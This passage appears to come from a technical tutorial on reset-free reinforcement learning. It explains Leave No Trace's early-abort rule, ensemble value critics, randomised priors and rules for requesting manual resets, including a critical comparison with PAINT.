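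Yun and colleagues prove that if time runs out with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, the combined number, a discounted value, equals the probability of getting back without a failure before this random deadline. At $\gamma=0.99$ the deadline falls after about 100 steps on average. A real reset episode has a fixed limit instead, so a reset policy that reliably takes 120 steps to get back can score 0.30 and still finish in time on every attempt.

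Leave No Trace also shows that in a deterministic environment, the discounted value is above zero exactly when the reset policy returns to the start. With a perfect critic, any threshold above zero would then only limit how many steps the return could take. Learned critics are never that exact, so a small positive output may be an error or may mean that the return takes many steps.

One way to make the reset critic's score depend less on speed is to use a discount factor closer to 1. At 0.999, the slow but certain reset scores about 0.89 and the risky one about 0.47, so a threshold between those scores separates them. But a threshold of 0.1 then allows a certain reset that takes about 2,300 steps, so the step limit has to rule out slow resets. The critic also learns more slowly, because information about success has to pass back through longer chains of estimates.

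### Thresholds on shaped rewards

With shaped rewards, quite different sequences of future rewards can add up to the same total, so the thresholds aren't percentages, even though the scale runs up to 100. Eysenbach and colleagues used a default threshold of 10 and tried 80 on the puck task.

A value of 10 could come from a reward of 0.1 at every step forever, so the agent never gets back. It could come from no reward for 229 steps and then full reward forever, which is a slow but successful reset. Or it could come from full reward for about ten steps and nothing afterwards, as when the agent stands in the starting area for a moment and then falls over.

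A reset policy that settles at a reward of 0.75 per step clears the 0.7 cut-off for a completed reset, but the value of staying there is only 75. If the threshold is 80 and the reset policy can't reach higher rewards from there, the forward policy would start its next episode and fail the check on its first action.

Adding 0.1 to every reset reward raises every reset value by 10, so it doesn't change which reset policy is best. But if the original rewards were never negative and the threshold were 10, the robot would never abort early. Designers can shift or rescale rewards fairly freely in ordinary reinforcement learning, but here doing so changes when the robot aborts. When Kim and colleagues reran Leave No Trace for comparison, they used a threshold of 20 with shaped reset rewards and 0.1 with sparse ones.

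### A corridor with a pit

Take a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 10, with a pit at cell 11 that the agent can never leave. The agent starts in cell 0, and the forward policy always proposes a step to the right. The reset policy earns 1 on the step that reaches cell 0, and $\gamma=0.9$. The proposed step happens at time 0, so a certain return that takes $T$ further steps scores $0.9^T$. (Yun and colleagues count the proposed step as well, which would raise every exponent here by one.)

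A fully trained reset policy always steps left. If the agent steps right from cell $s$, it lands in cell $s+1$ and needs $s+1$ steps to get back, so the reset value is $0.9^{s+1}$ for every cell $s$ up to 9. Stepping right from cell 10 leads into the pit, so the value there is 0.

An untrained reset policy can be modelled as one that steps left or right with equal probability. Let $h(x)$ be the discounted chance of reaching cell 0 from cell $x$ before falling into the pit. Then $h(0)=1$, $h(11)=0$, and in between

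$$h(x)=0.9\times\tfrac12\big[h(x-1)+h(x+1)\big].$$

The reset value of stepping right from cell $s$ is $h(s+1)$. Solving these equations gives the following values, shown with the decision for a threshold of 0.3.

| Cell $s$ | Step right, trained reset policy | Decision | Step right, untrained reset policy | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | act | 0.63 | act |
| 1 | 0.81 | act | 0.39 | act |
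| 2 | 0.73 | act | 0.25 | **abort** |
| 4 | 0.59 | act | 0.10 | **abort** |
| 7 | 0.43 | act | 0.02 | **abort** |
| 9 | 0.35 | act | 0.01 | **abort** |
| 10 | 0 | **abort** | 0 | **abort** |

With the trained reset policy, the abort happens in cell 10, at the last possible moment, so the forward policy can use the whole corridor. With the untrained reset policy, the abort happens in cell 2, and the forward policy can't explore the rest.

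Cell 10 also shows why the check needs the proposed action. Under the trained reset policy, stepping left from cell 10 is worth $0.9^9\approx 0.39$, which is above the threshold. A program that checked only the value of being in cell 10 would therefore let the forward policy step into the pit.

The untrained policy scores low mostly because it wanders on its way to cell 0. From cell 3, an agent that moves at random scores only 0.25, even though it would reach cell 0 before the pit with probability $8/11$, or 73%, given unlimited time. An abort in cell 2 isn't fully safe, because nothing checks the reset policy's moves. From there, the random reset policy would eventually fall into the pit in $2/11$ of cases, about 18%.

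Raising the threshold to 0.4 moves the trained policy's abort back from cell 10 to cell 8. Stepping right from cell 8 is safe because the agent would be certain to return from cell 9, but the return takes nine steps and $0.9^9$ is below 0.4.

### Where aborts occurred in the grid worlds

Eysenbach and colleagues first tried the rule in two small grid worlds, where they counted the early aborts in each cell and averaged the counts over ten runs. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. Some cells were absorbing, so an agent that entered one was stuck until a manual reset.

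In the first grid, most aborts happened next to the starting cell. An absorbing cell lay just to the south-east, and the forward policy repeatedly chose moves into it. The aborts were concentrated there partly because every forward episode begins at the start, so a danger nearby causes many more aborts than an equal danger in a far corner. Abort counts are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a cell is. A cell with no aborts may be safe, or the forward policy may never have reached it.

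The second grid had two goals, one of which was absorbing, meaning the agent couldn't leave it. The cell next to that goal had a much higher abort count than the others. A single count doesn't show whether the forward policy has learned to go elsewhere or still proposes the forbidden step in every episode, but plotting the counts over time would. Raising the threshold in these grid worlds led to fewer manual resets.

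### How the boundary moves outward

As the reset policy improves, the same threshold lets the task policy go farther before an abort. Suppose the reset policy in the corridor has learned to step left 80% of the time and still steps right otherwise. At a threshold of 0.3, the abort now comes in cell 7. Over training, the boundary would move from cell 2 through cell 7 to cell 10.

Leave No Trace tracks this movement by plotting the state of the simulation just before each early abort. In a task where the forward policy had to insert a peg into a hole, early aborts at first kept the arm near its starting position, far from the hole. Later aborts happened closer and closer to the hole, until the arm could complete the insertion. In the cliff task, a simulated two-legged runner got further from its starting point as training went on, and the aborts then settled just before the edge. The aborts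 stopped moving outward where the irreversible states began, which is what the rule should achieve, though the check still missed some falls.

On the real robot arm, the forward policy's reward dipped while the reset policy was interrupting it most often, then gradually rose as the forward policy learned to finish the task without triggering aborts. A similar dip early in training isn't necessarily a sign of a fault.

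The movement also gives the reset policy a *curriculum*, a series of practice problems that get harder as the learner improves. The reset policy takes over wherever the abort happens, so it starts near home at first and further away later. The curriculum is most useful when the designer wants the skill that the reset policy is learning, as in the peg insertion task of Eysenbach and colleagues.

In the peg insertion task, the forward policy pulled the peg out until an early abort occurred, and the reset policy then tried to put it back. Random movement from a distance almost never gets the peg into the hole to earn the reward. A manual reset puts the peg in the hole, which gives an example of the finished state but not of the motion that leads to it. But from a few millimetres away, even a poor policy sometimes succeeds. As the reset policy's value estimates rose, the aborts happened further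 from the hole, and the insertion problem gradually became harder.

Eysenbach and colleagues compared this with an insert-only learner, which had no removal policy. They moved the peg out of the hole before every attempt. They tested both learners from positions outside the hole. The insert-only learner's reward never improved. Leave No Trace solved the task, and its count of manual resets levelled off after about a million steps.

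The result is good evidence that starting near the hole helps. It is weaker evidence that the abort rule helps, because the two learners differed in more than aborts. The removal policy always began in the hole, so it would have produced some starts near the hole even if it had run for a fixed number of steps. The experiment didn't include a comparison with the same two policies and no aborts, which would have isolated the rule's contribution.

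The boundary can also fail to move, as it did when Kim and colleagues reran Leave No Trace with a sparse reset reward. On a similar task, in which the forward policy removes the peg, the forward share was 0.6% and 35% of reset attempts succeeded. With a shaped reset reward, the figures were 49% and 93%. Kim and colleagues used different thresholds from the original paper, and their sparse reward had no motor penalty, so these settings may explain the contrast with the original success. The result does show that the curriculum can need adjustment.

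The idea of practising from near the goal first predates Leave No Trace. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had a simulated arm learn to put a ring on a peg and a key in a lock from starting positions that spread outward from the goal. The final aim was to succeed from anywhere within 40 cm. Eysenbach and colleagues regard this approach as a special case of their method, with the forward policy choosing the starting positions. The earlier method requires being able to place the robot in any state, which is easy in a simulator, whereas in Leave No Trace the robot moves itself there.

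This kind of curriculum needs care, because *IndustReal* (2023), a later paper on robotic assembly, reports that simply increasing the starting distance failed for peg insertion. Once the peg began above the hole, the agent stopped improving, probably because its policy had become too specialised for a partly inserted peg. *IndustReal* fixed this by sampling starting heights from the whole range from the beginning and raising only the lower end over time. Leave No Trace can't fully adopt this fix, because the early abort rules out distant starts until the reset policy has learned to return from them. A builder can still include easier starts by ending some forward episodes at random before they reach the boundary and by keeping old transitions in the replay buffer.

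Pulling a peg out of a hole is easier than putting it in, because removal needs no precise alignment. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this to generate training data in *Visual-Tactile Peg-in-Hole Assembly Learning from Peg-out-of-Hole Disassembly*. They train a removal policy in simulation, reverse its recorded movements, and use the reversed movements to help train an insertion policy. The insertion policy's success rate was 18.1% higher than that of policies trained from scratch. A peg rarely jams or scrapes against the rim on its way out, but an inserting arm has to cope with both, so they added random sideways movements near the hole to produce those contacts. The reset policy in Leave No Trace practises the insertion itself, so it meets real jams without such additions, but it has to learn the motion by trial and error.

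### Dangers the agent hasn't met

Eysenbach and colleagues concede that the agent can't avoid a kind of danger it has never met, and the corridor shows why. Suppose the agent has practised in cells 0 to 10 but never stepped into cell 11. Its critic has learned values for stepping right that fall smoothly by 10% per cell, to 0.35 in cell 9. If the network continues that pattern, it predicts $0.9^{11}\approx 0.31$ for the step from cell 10. This is above the threshold of 0.3, so the agent walks into the pit.

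A critic that stores a separate value for each state-action pair wouldn't extrapolate, but each untried action would keep its initial value. If the values start at 0, the forward policy can't take its first step out of cell 0. If they start at 1, the program allows every untried action, including the fatal one.

Even after the fall, the estimate takes time to come down, because the critic first has to learn that the pit itself is worthless. Steps inside the pit earn no reward and lead back to the pit. If the critic bootstraps from its own estimate there, each complete update multiplies that estimate by $\gamma$, so halving it takes about 69 updates at $\gamma=0.99$. A program can shorten this by treating the manual reset as terminal for the reset critic, which immediately sets the future value after the last step before a person intervenes to 0. With a shaped reward that rewards partial progress,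 the earlier steps in the pit would still have some value.

How much one accident helps prevent others depends on how the network generalizes. Losing a few pucks over the left edge of a table may lower the reset values near the right edge too, if the network has learned about edges in general. It is unlikely to lower the values for a puck about to wedge under the arm, so the robot will probably have to get stuck that way at least once before those values fall.

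## Using several value networks to allow for uncertainty

In the corridor, a single network's estimate of 0.31 was enough to let the agent step into the pit. If the estimated reset value of a safe action is too low, the program aborts and the forward policy loses some practice, but if the estimate for a fatal action is too high, the puck goes over the edge and someone has to fetch it.

Overestimates are also a particular risk where the abort matters most, because each accident adds only one push over the edge to the data, while there may be thousands of harmless pushes nearby. Kim and colleagues say they don't base the abort on a single network because it can overestimate values in regions without training data.

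### Three rules for combining the values

Eysenbach and colleagues train an ensemble of several value networks on the same problem and compare their outputs. The technique comes from *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), in which one network branches into several output "heads". Each head starts from its own random weights and trains on its own random subsample of the data. Statisticians call this resampling the bootstrap, which is unrelated to the bootstrapping of value targets described earlier. *Leave No Trace* mentions only the different random weights. The networks should agree where they have plenty of data and, because they started from different weights, make different guesses elsewhere.

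Each policy has its own ensemble, but only the reset policy's ensemble determines the aborts. The default was 20 networks in the continuous tasks and 5 in the grid worlds. The ensemble gives several reset values for each proposed action, so the program needs a rule for comparing them with the abort threshold. Suppose five networks give 8, 12, 15, 22 and 31, and the threshold is 10.

| Rule | Early abort if | Number compared with 10 | Decision |
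| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | all values are below the threshold | highest value, 31 | act |
| Realist | the mean is below the threshold | mean, 17.6 | act |
| Pessimistic | any value is below the threshold | lowest value, 8 | **abort** |

At a threshold of 20, the realist rule would also abort, while the optimistic rule would abort only at a threshold above 31. Moving the threshold can therefore make any of the rules stricter or looser, so it may not be clear why the choice of rule matters.

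The choice of rule matters because the networks' values vary more for some actions than for others. Suppose a second action has values of 16, 17, 17, 18 and 20. Its mean is also 17.6, so the realist rule treats the two actions alike at every threshold. With a threshold of 10, the pessimistic rule rejects the first action and allows the second. The realist rule averages out the errors of individual networks but otherwise ignores the spread of their values. The optimistic rule is more likely to allow an action when the spread is wide, because at least one value is then more likely to clear the threshold. This helps exploration but increases the risk of a manual reset.

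Disagreement measures a lack of knowledge, not risk. If a push sends the puck over the edge half the time and the robot has tried it a thousand times, well-trained networks will all predict about the same middling value. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the difference with a coin. After many tosses, an observer is nearly certain that the chance of heads is one half, but still can't predict the next toss. Disagreement also doesn't prove that an action is unsafe. Among critics that predict future costs, it can come from thin data or unstable training, according to *BCPPO* (2026).

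In *Safe Resetless Reinforcement Learning*, Gottwald, Schier and Rosenhahn (2024) combined an ensemble method with distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the spread of possible outcomes as well as their average. Their agent needed fewer human interventions than earlier methods in a mobile robot task.

### What the original experiments found

Eysenbach and colleagues varied the size of the ensemble from 1 to 50 on the pushing task. With a single network, the agent failed to learn the task and still needed many manual resets. The network's values were probably too low for some useful pushes and too high for some that led to manual resets. If they had been too low everywhere, the robot would have stayed near its starting position and seldom needed help. The experiment may also have shrunk the forward policy's ensemble, in which case part of the failure may be unrelated to aborts.

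The paper is inconsistent about how ensemble size affects reward. According to the text, increasing the size slightly reduced manual resets "without affecting the reward", but according to the figure's caption, larger ensembles led to higher reward. Both could be true if reward rose between one network and a few and then levelled off, but the paper doesn't state this.

The fall in manual resets is also hard to interpret. The default pessimistic rule uses the lowest value in the ensemble, and the lowest of 50 values is usually lower than the lowest of 5. Adding networks therefore makes the check stricter, much as raising the threshold would. A fairer comparison would adjust the threshold for each ensemble size to keep the forward share the same.

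In the grid world, only the optimistic rule explored efficiently. The realist and pessimistic agents failed to solve the task when the threshold was too high. A likely reason is that untried actions in a grid world keep their initial values, which are random here. Suppose five ensemble members start with independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.4. The optimistic rule blocks an untried action only if all five values are below 0.4, which has probability $0.4^5$, or about 1%. The realist rule blocks it if their mean is below 0.4, which has probability of about 22%. The pessimistic rule blocks it if at least one value is below 0.4, which has probability $1-0.6^5$, or about 92%. The pessimistic rule would therefore block nearly every untried action, and it would keep blocking them because the forward policy could never try them and show that they are safe.

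In the continuous tasks, the choice of rule made relatively little difference to manual resets or final performance. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from less biased predictions in unfamiliar states and little from the rule. They add that value functions may generalize better in continuous spaces, where trying one push also changes the estimates for similar pushes.

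A less flattering explanation is that the networks hardly disagreed. Their lowest, mean and highest values would then be nearly equal, and all three rules would make the same decisions. The published results can't rule this out, but a builder can easily check by logging all three values at each step and counting how often the rules would have decided differently.

### False alarms and shared errors

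The pessimistic rule looks unworkable on paper. Suppose each of 20 networks has an independent 2% chance of giving a safe action a falsely low value. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 0.33,$$

so the rule would abort on about a third of safe actions. With 5 networks the figure would be about 10%, and with 50 it would be about 64%. At 33% per step, the forward policy would get through ten safe steps in a row less than 2% of the time.

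Eysenbach and colleagues used 20 networks with this rule, and their forward policies learned. False low values must therefore have been much rarer than 2%, or they must have occurred in several networks at once. Some correlation is almost certain, because the networks have the same architecture and learn from the same experience. If the errors coincided perfectly, the false alarm rate would stay at 2% no matter how many networks there were.

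Correlation between the networks' errors also weakens the protection. Suppose each network has a 30% chance of overrating a certain fatal push enough to allow it. Five networks with independent errors would all do so only about 0.2% of the time, so the pessimistic rule would nearly always catch the push. If the errors coincided perfectly, the rule would miss it 30% of the time, just as a single network would. Errors might coincide in the corridor, for example, if all the networks extended the same trend into the pit.

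Saving computation can make the correlation worse. An ensemble of $K$ separate networks takes $K$ times as much computation to train and run, so designers often let the members share all but their last layers. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) warns that such members receive the same training signals through the shared layers and converge towards the same function, so their disagreement can collapse. It proposes penalising similarity between the members' activations, which makes them about as diverse as separate networks while using about as much computation as one network.

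### Fixed random networks as a source of disagreement

Osband and colleagues identify a deeper problem with bootstrap ensembles. All their uncertainty comes from the observed data, so if an agent has never received a reward, every member may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. Resets can produce the opposite error. If every reset so far has succeeded, every network may learn that the agent is certain to get back to its starting state from anywhere, and all of them will then predict a successful reset even after the first fatal push.

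Their remedy is to add a second network to each member. This *randomised prior function* $p_k$ has random weights that never change, and the member's prediction is the sum

$$Q_k(s,a)=f_{\theta_k}(s,a)+p_k(s,a).$$

Training adjusts only $f_{\theta_k}$, so that the sum fits the data. Suppose the correct value in a familiar state is 0.5, and two members have priors of 2 and −1 there. Their trainable parts learn −1.5 and 1.5, so both sums are 0.5. In an unfamiliar state, the priors might be −2 and 3. The trainable parts haven't learned to cancel those numbers, so the sums will probably differ widely. Osband and colleagues prove that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this procedure gives exactly the uncertainty that Bayesian statistics prescribes, but there is no such guarantee for neural networks.

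Kim and colleagues adopted these priors for the reset critic because they found ordinary ensembles "not varied enough". They used five members instead of 20 and multiplied the priors by 3. An early abort happens when the mean estimated probability of a successful reset falls below the threshold. Training uses the minimum instead of the mean. The target for each transition comes from the lowest of the five estimates for the next step, and the reset policy learns to choose actions for which even the lowest estimate is high.

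Leave No Trace says that this combination encourages resets when data are lacking, but the mean alone provides little caution. With five networks and a threshold of 0.1, an abort happens only if the five estimates add up to less than 0.5. A single estimate of a 50% chance of return therefore prevents an abort, even if the other four estimates are zero.

More of the caution probably comes from training with the minimum, which turns disagreement about one step into a low value for the step before. Suppose a push moves the puck to an unfamiliar spot, where the five estimates for the reset policy's next move are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.05. Once that push is in the training data, all five members learn a value of about 0.05 for it. Their mean is then below 0.1, so the next attempt at the same push triggers an abort.

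Because the program takes a minimum at every step of a long return, small errors can accumulate into excessive pessimism. Osband and colleagues avoid this by training each network on its own targets, which also preserves the disagreement between networks as it passes back from step to step. Kim and colleagues describe an overly pessimistic reset agent as a common failure, which a high reset success rate can hide. When they reran Leave No Trace with sparse reset rewards on the cliff walker, 94.9% of resets succeeded, but the forward share was only 0.1%.

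Their experiments don't isolate the effect of the priors. The comparison with Leave No Trace also changed the ensemble size, the abort rule and how the reset policy learned, and they did not run their own method without the priors.

### How well disagreement detects unfamiliar states

In *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) regard independently trained value networks as a reliable standard because their disagreement correlates well with the true error, but training them takes a lot of computation. They tested a substitute that needs less computation on grid tasks where an agent, trained on a fixed set of data, had to reject tasks it couldn't do, which is close to what an early abort requires. The substitute did about as well as large ensembles.

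It uses a fixed random network $g$ and trains a second network to reproduce it by ordinary value learning, with the artificial reward $g(s,a)-\gamma g(s',a')$. If the data cover everything the policy will do from a state onwards, the second network can recover $g$. Otherwise the two networks still differ, and the squared difference is used as the uncertainty. The measure therefore responds to missing data anywhere along the policy's future path. This suits resets, because even when the puck is in a familiar position, the way back may pass through positions the robot has never tried.

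Variance among critics does not always reveal unfamiliar conditions. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) measured this variance while changing the mass of a simulated four-legged robot. Two earlier ensemble methods failed to separate familiar masses from unfamiliar ones, and two others separated them inconsistently. Adding a training term that pushes the critics to make different errors on data from a deliberately altered simulator made the separation reliable. Such data give the ensemble examples of unfamiliar conditions, which a robot learning from scratch on a real table doesn't have.

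They also used the variance to decide whether a policy was ready for a real ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. On that basis, they rejected a policy trained with up to 1 kg of added or removed mass and approved one trained with up to 3 kg. The approved policy then walked on three surfaces with a 3 kg load without failing. This was one decision about a whole policy, which is easier than judging each action as it comes.

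*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of random priors. The first experiment trained networks on three separate clusters of points along a line. Both a plain ensemble of ten and an ensemble with standard random priors became confident in wrong predictions between the clusters. The standard priors were almost straight lines there, so fitting the data at the clusters also determined the predictions in between. On a table with a hole in the middle, an ensemble trained on data from both sides might be confident about the hole for the same reason.

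They then measured detection on eight standard datasets, holding out the middle third of each. The score is the chance that the model is more uncertain about an unfamiliar input it gets badly wrong than about a familiar one. Guessing would score 0.5. The plain ensemble averaged 0.734 and standard priors averaged 0.749. Priors built from random waves, which vary more over short distances, reached 0.844.

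Those were ordinary prediction problems. When Diaz-Bone and colleagues used the wave priors in value functions with the usual training method, uncertainty in a pole-balancing task was nearly the same in familiar and unfamiliar states. The fixed prior $g$ enters the training target as if it were part of the reward, changing $r$ to

$$\tilde r=r+\gamma g(s',a')-g(s,a),$$

and the resulting noise spreads through the value estimates. Training separate networks to learn the reward, cancel the prior and pass uncertainty backwards largely fixed this, though the best wavelength still varied by task. Kim and colleagues train a classifier with a different loss, but its targets also depend on its own estimates for the next step, priors included, so their reset critic may have the same problem.

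Ensembles that predict the next state instead of a value have similar limits. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, injected nine kinds of fault into a simulated lunar lander. Ensemble disagreement ranked fourth among eight detectors, scoring 0.720 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. To catch 95% of the faulty steps, it would have had to flag 64% of the normal ones. The best detector scored 0.874, but it compares predictions with the state that follows, so it can't stop an action before it is taken.

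Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a case where disagreement between networks fell as their predictions got worse. They trained three networks to predict how a block moves when a simulated arm pushes it, then made the floor slippery partway through a run. The prediction error rose to 2.79 times its normal size, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times. The networks' inputs included the block's position but not how it had responded to earlier pushes, so their predictions didn't reflect the change. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble wouldn't help, because its members would all lack the same information.

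A builder can find out which problem a system has by saving every network's reset value for the last few forward actions before each manual reset. If the networks disagreed and the rule still let the robot act, a stricter rule or a higher threshold would help. If all the values were high, the networks shared the same error, and correcting it requires different data, priors or sensor inputs.

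## Deciding when to ask a person for a reset

Early aborts miss some dangers, and the reset policy can itself cause accidents, so the puck will sometimes end up on the floor. The robot is meant to run without anyone watching it, so the program needs a rule for deciding when to ask a person for a reset.

### Counting failed attempts

Leave No Trace calls for a manual reset after $N$ failed reset attempts in a row. Eysenbach and colleagues allowed one attempt by default and two in their main comparison with episodic training.

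Leave No Trace describes $N$ failed resets as a necessary but not sufficient sign of an irreversible state. If no policy can bring the puck back, the reset policy will fail $N$ times. But a reset policy that hasn't yet learned how to bring the puck back can also fail $N$ times, even when the puck is within reach. And $N$ failures aren't necessary if the test for a completed reset is loose enough to accept a puck that has stopped near its mark but just out of reach.

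A larger $N$ avoids some unnecessary calls but wastes more time after each real accident. Suppose forward and reset episodes each last 300 steps and the robot takes 25 steps a second. With $N=1$, the call comes 12 seconds after the reset policy takes over. With $N=4$, the robot spends 48 to 84 seconds on a puck it can't reach, depending on how soon early aborts end the forward episodes in between. It learns almost nothing about the task in that time. Eysenbach and colleagues advise setting $N$ according to how burdensome a manual reset is, but give no formula.

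Bayes' rule gives a rough one. Suppose 10% of the states from which the reset policy starts are irreversible, and that from the others each attempt succeeds half the time. After $k$ failures, the probability that the state is irreversible is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times 0.5^{k}},$$

which is 18% after one failure and 64% after four. Another attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success, multiplied by the cost of a manual reset, exceeds the cost of the attempt. Let an attempt and the forward episode that follows it take 24 seconds together. The program should then call after one failure if a manual reset costs 30 seconds of robot time, after four if it costs two minutes, and after six if it costs five minutes.

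Early in training, the reset policy might succeed only 5% of the time from a reversible state. Four failures then raise the probability that the state is irreversible only from 10% to 12%. The program should still call someone, even though the state is probably reversible, because the next attempt has only about a 4% chance of working.

This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which is optimistic. A gripper that hovers above the cube without grasping it will probably do the same on the next attempt, so extra attempts help less than the formula implies.

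In the pushing task, Eysenbach and colleagues found that giving the reset policy one attempt before asking for a manual reset led to 64% fewer manual resets than episodic training. Allowing four attempts cut the number by a further factor of 2.5, and the reward fell by less than 25%. In the cliff cheetah task, more attempts reduced manual resets almost to zero without changing the reward.

The pushing robot may have made fewer calls partly because it waited longer before each one. When $N$ is larger, a stuck agent uses more steps before it calls for help, so it makes fewer calls in a run of fixed length even if none of the extra attempts succeeds. With four attempts, this alone could cut the calls by up to a factor of four, so we can't tell from the 2.5-fold cut how often the robot recovered on its own. The cheetah result is more convincing, because a cheetah at the bottom of a cliff would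 still have needed a manual reset eventually. Most of the calls it made when it had only one attempt must have come from states it could recover from.

### Learning to recognise irreversible states

Xie and colleagues presented the main challenge to this rule in 2022. Their method, PAINT (short for "proactive agent interventions"), trains a classifier to estimate whether the current state is reversible. It requests a manual reset when the estimate falls below 0.5, without waiting for the robot to fail at anything.

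The classifier learns from human labels, but a person doesn't have to label every step. Once a run reaches an irreversible state, every later state is also irreversible. A run between two manual resets therefore changes from reversible to irreversible at most once, and binary search can find that point. The person looks at the middle of the run and judges whether the robot could still have recovered from there. If so, the search moves to the later half, and if not, to the earlier half. Labelling a run of 25,000 steps this way takes about 15 answers instead of 25,000. The person gives these answers during the same visit as the reset.

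PAINT also uses the labels to teach the robot to avoid irreversible states. An ordinary critic learns only slowly that the floor is worthless, but PAINT writes the answer in directly. Let $\hat R(s')$ be 1 if the next state is reversible and 0 if it isn't, and let $R_{min}$ be the lowest reward the task can give. The target for the critic is

$$y=\hat R(s')\big(r+\gamma Q(s',a')\big)+\big(1-\hat R(s')\big)\frac{R_{min}-\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

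The last fraction is the value of receiving slightly less than the worst possible reward forever. With $R_{min}=0$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it is −10. A push that sends the puck over the edge gets this value as soon as it is labeled. The appendix lists $\epsilon$ as −0.1 for the two object-handling tasks, which would give an irreversible state a value of +10 in the printed formula. This is presumably a sign error, but anyone copying the setting should check it.

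States from the current run have no labels yet, so the program uses the classifier's output for $\hat R$. In a task where a gripper moves a mug around a tabletop, the agent succeeded almost every time with the classifier's predictions, but only about 60% of the time when the program treated all unlabelled states as reversible.

Xie and colleagues prove that if the classifier's error is at most $\delta$ in every state, the learned policy loses at most

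$$\frac{2\delta\,(R_{max}-R_{min}+\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in value compared with the best policy. The bound is too loose to be of much use to a builder. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\epsilon=0$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it equals $20{,}000\,\delta$, while the values themselves span only 100. It therefore guarantees nothing unless the classifier is within 0.005 of the truth everywhere.

### How fair was the comparison with Leave No Trace?

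Xie and colleagues compared PAINT with Leave No Trace on the mug task, where dropping the mug beyond a marked line is irreversible, and on a peg insertion task with a narrow table and no raised edges. PAINT needed 80 manual resets for the mug and 124 for the peg, roughly one per 25,000 steps. Leave No Trace needed significantly more. Across their experiments, PAINT needed up to about 15 times fewer manual resets than an earlier method.

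Their version of Leave No Trace did use early aborts, but it differed from PAINT in several ways that affect the count.

| | Leave No Trace, as rerun | PAINT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls a person when | one 300-step reset attempt ends more than 0.1 from the starting state | the classifier's estimate of reversibility is below 0.5 |
| Return policy aims for | the starting state | any state like those in the demonstrations |
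| Avoids irreversible states through | early aborts | the penalty in the value target |
| Reversibility labels, mug task | none | 1,021 |
| Reversibility labels, peg task | none | 2,083 |

Suppose a label takes a person 5 seconds and a manual reset takes 30. In the mug task, PAINT's resets would take 40 minutes and its labels another 85. In the peg task, the resets would take about an hour and the labels almost three. Counting only resets would therefore leave out around 70% of the person's work. PAINT could still take less of the person's time than Leave No Trace. If Leave No Trace needed the full 15 times as many resets for the mug, they would take ten hours, against about two for PAINT's resets and labels combined. The labels also don't cause extra interruptions, since the person is already there.

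For the mug task, Xie and colleagues also supplied 1,000 randomly generated examples of irreversible states before training. The count of 1,021 labels apparently excludes these examples, because it averages about 13 labels per reset, close to what binary search needs. Leave No Trace has no classifier to learn from such examples. Both methods received the same demonstrations of doing the task and of returning to the start, 50 of each for the mug and 12 of each for the peg.

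Leave No Trace asked a person for a reset after the reset policy had failed once. Its experiments had shown that allowing more attempts could reduce the number of requests by a factor of 2.5 in the pushing task. A similar reduction here would shrink a 15-fold difference to sixfold, but would also lower task performance somewhat.

The two methods also requested resets under different conditions. If the robot leaves the mug on the table but away from its starting position, Leave No Trace requests a reset, while PAINT continues without one. Some of PAINT's advantage may therefore come from its more forgiving return policy, which Xie and colleagues took from an earlier reset-free method called MEDAL. MEDAL on its own had no rule for requesting resets. It used about 10, all scheduled by the benchmark, and made little progress.

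The early aborts in the rerun were probably weak as well. The program aborted when the reset value fell below 0.1 for the mug or 0.005 for the peg. The reset policy earned 1 for every step it spent near the start, so at $\gamma=0.99$ a state from which it was sure to get back to the start in $T$ steps would have a value of about $100\times 0.99^T$. A threshold of 0.1 therefore allows trips back of up to about 690 steps, and 0.005 allows up to about 985, but the reset policy had only 300 steps. The description of the rerun also doesn't mention an ensemble, and a single network had failed to learn the pushing task in the original experiments.

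So the comparison supports the idea that labels can replace many resets, but it gives less evidence about how a well-tuned version of Leave No Trace would have performed.

### Using fewer or less reliable labels

Xie and colleagues tested ways to reduce the number of labels PAINT needs in a simulated maze with trenches. Standard PAINT needed about 3,260. When the program asked for a label only if the classifier's output was close to 0.5, fewer than 100 labels were enough for a similar success rate. When it asked only if an ensemble of classifiers disagreed, the best setting needed about 750.

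Wrong labels do more harm in binary search than in ordinary labelling, because one answer decides the labels of many states. Suppose the agent falls into a trench at step 400 of a 1,000-step run. If the person wrongly labels step 500 as reversible, the program marks the whole first half as reversible, including 100 steps spent in the trench. Xie and colleagues countered this by taking a majority vote over ten neighbouring states, which multiplies the number of labels the person must give. The agent then succeeded 60% of the time when 20% of the labels for states in the trenches were wrong, and 80% of the time when 20% of the labels for states beside the trenches were wrong.

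If the robot first meets a certain kind of accident late in training, the classifier may label the new state as reversible, and the call for help could come very late. Counting failed reset attempts doesn't have this weakness. On the benchmark, a scheduled reset would eventually free the robot, but in an ordinary laboratory it might wait hours for someone to come. A builder can use both rules, so that the robot calls early if the classifier detects a problem and otherwise calls once failed reset attempts reach a limit.

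Xie and colleagues also tried a version of the mug task in which the agent asked for a reset when the estimated value of its current state was low. This method needed about half as many resets as the classifier over the first million steps, but its final success rate was significantly lower. It still used the classifier to fill in missing labels, so the result doesn't show that a value estimate could replace the labels altogether.

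### Detecting a stuck robot without labels

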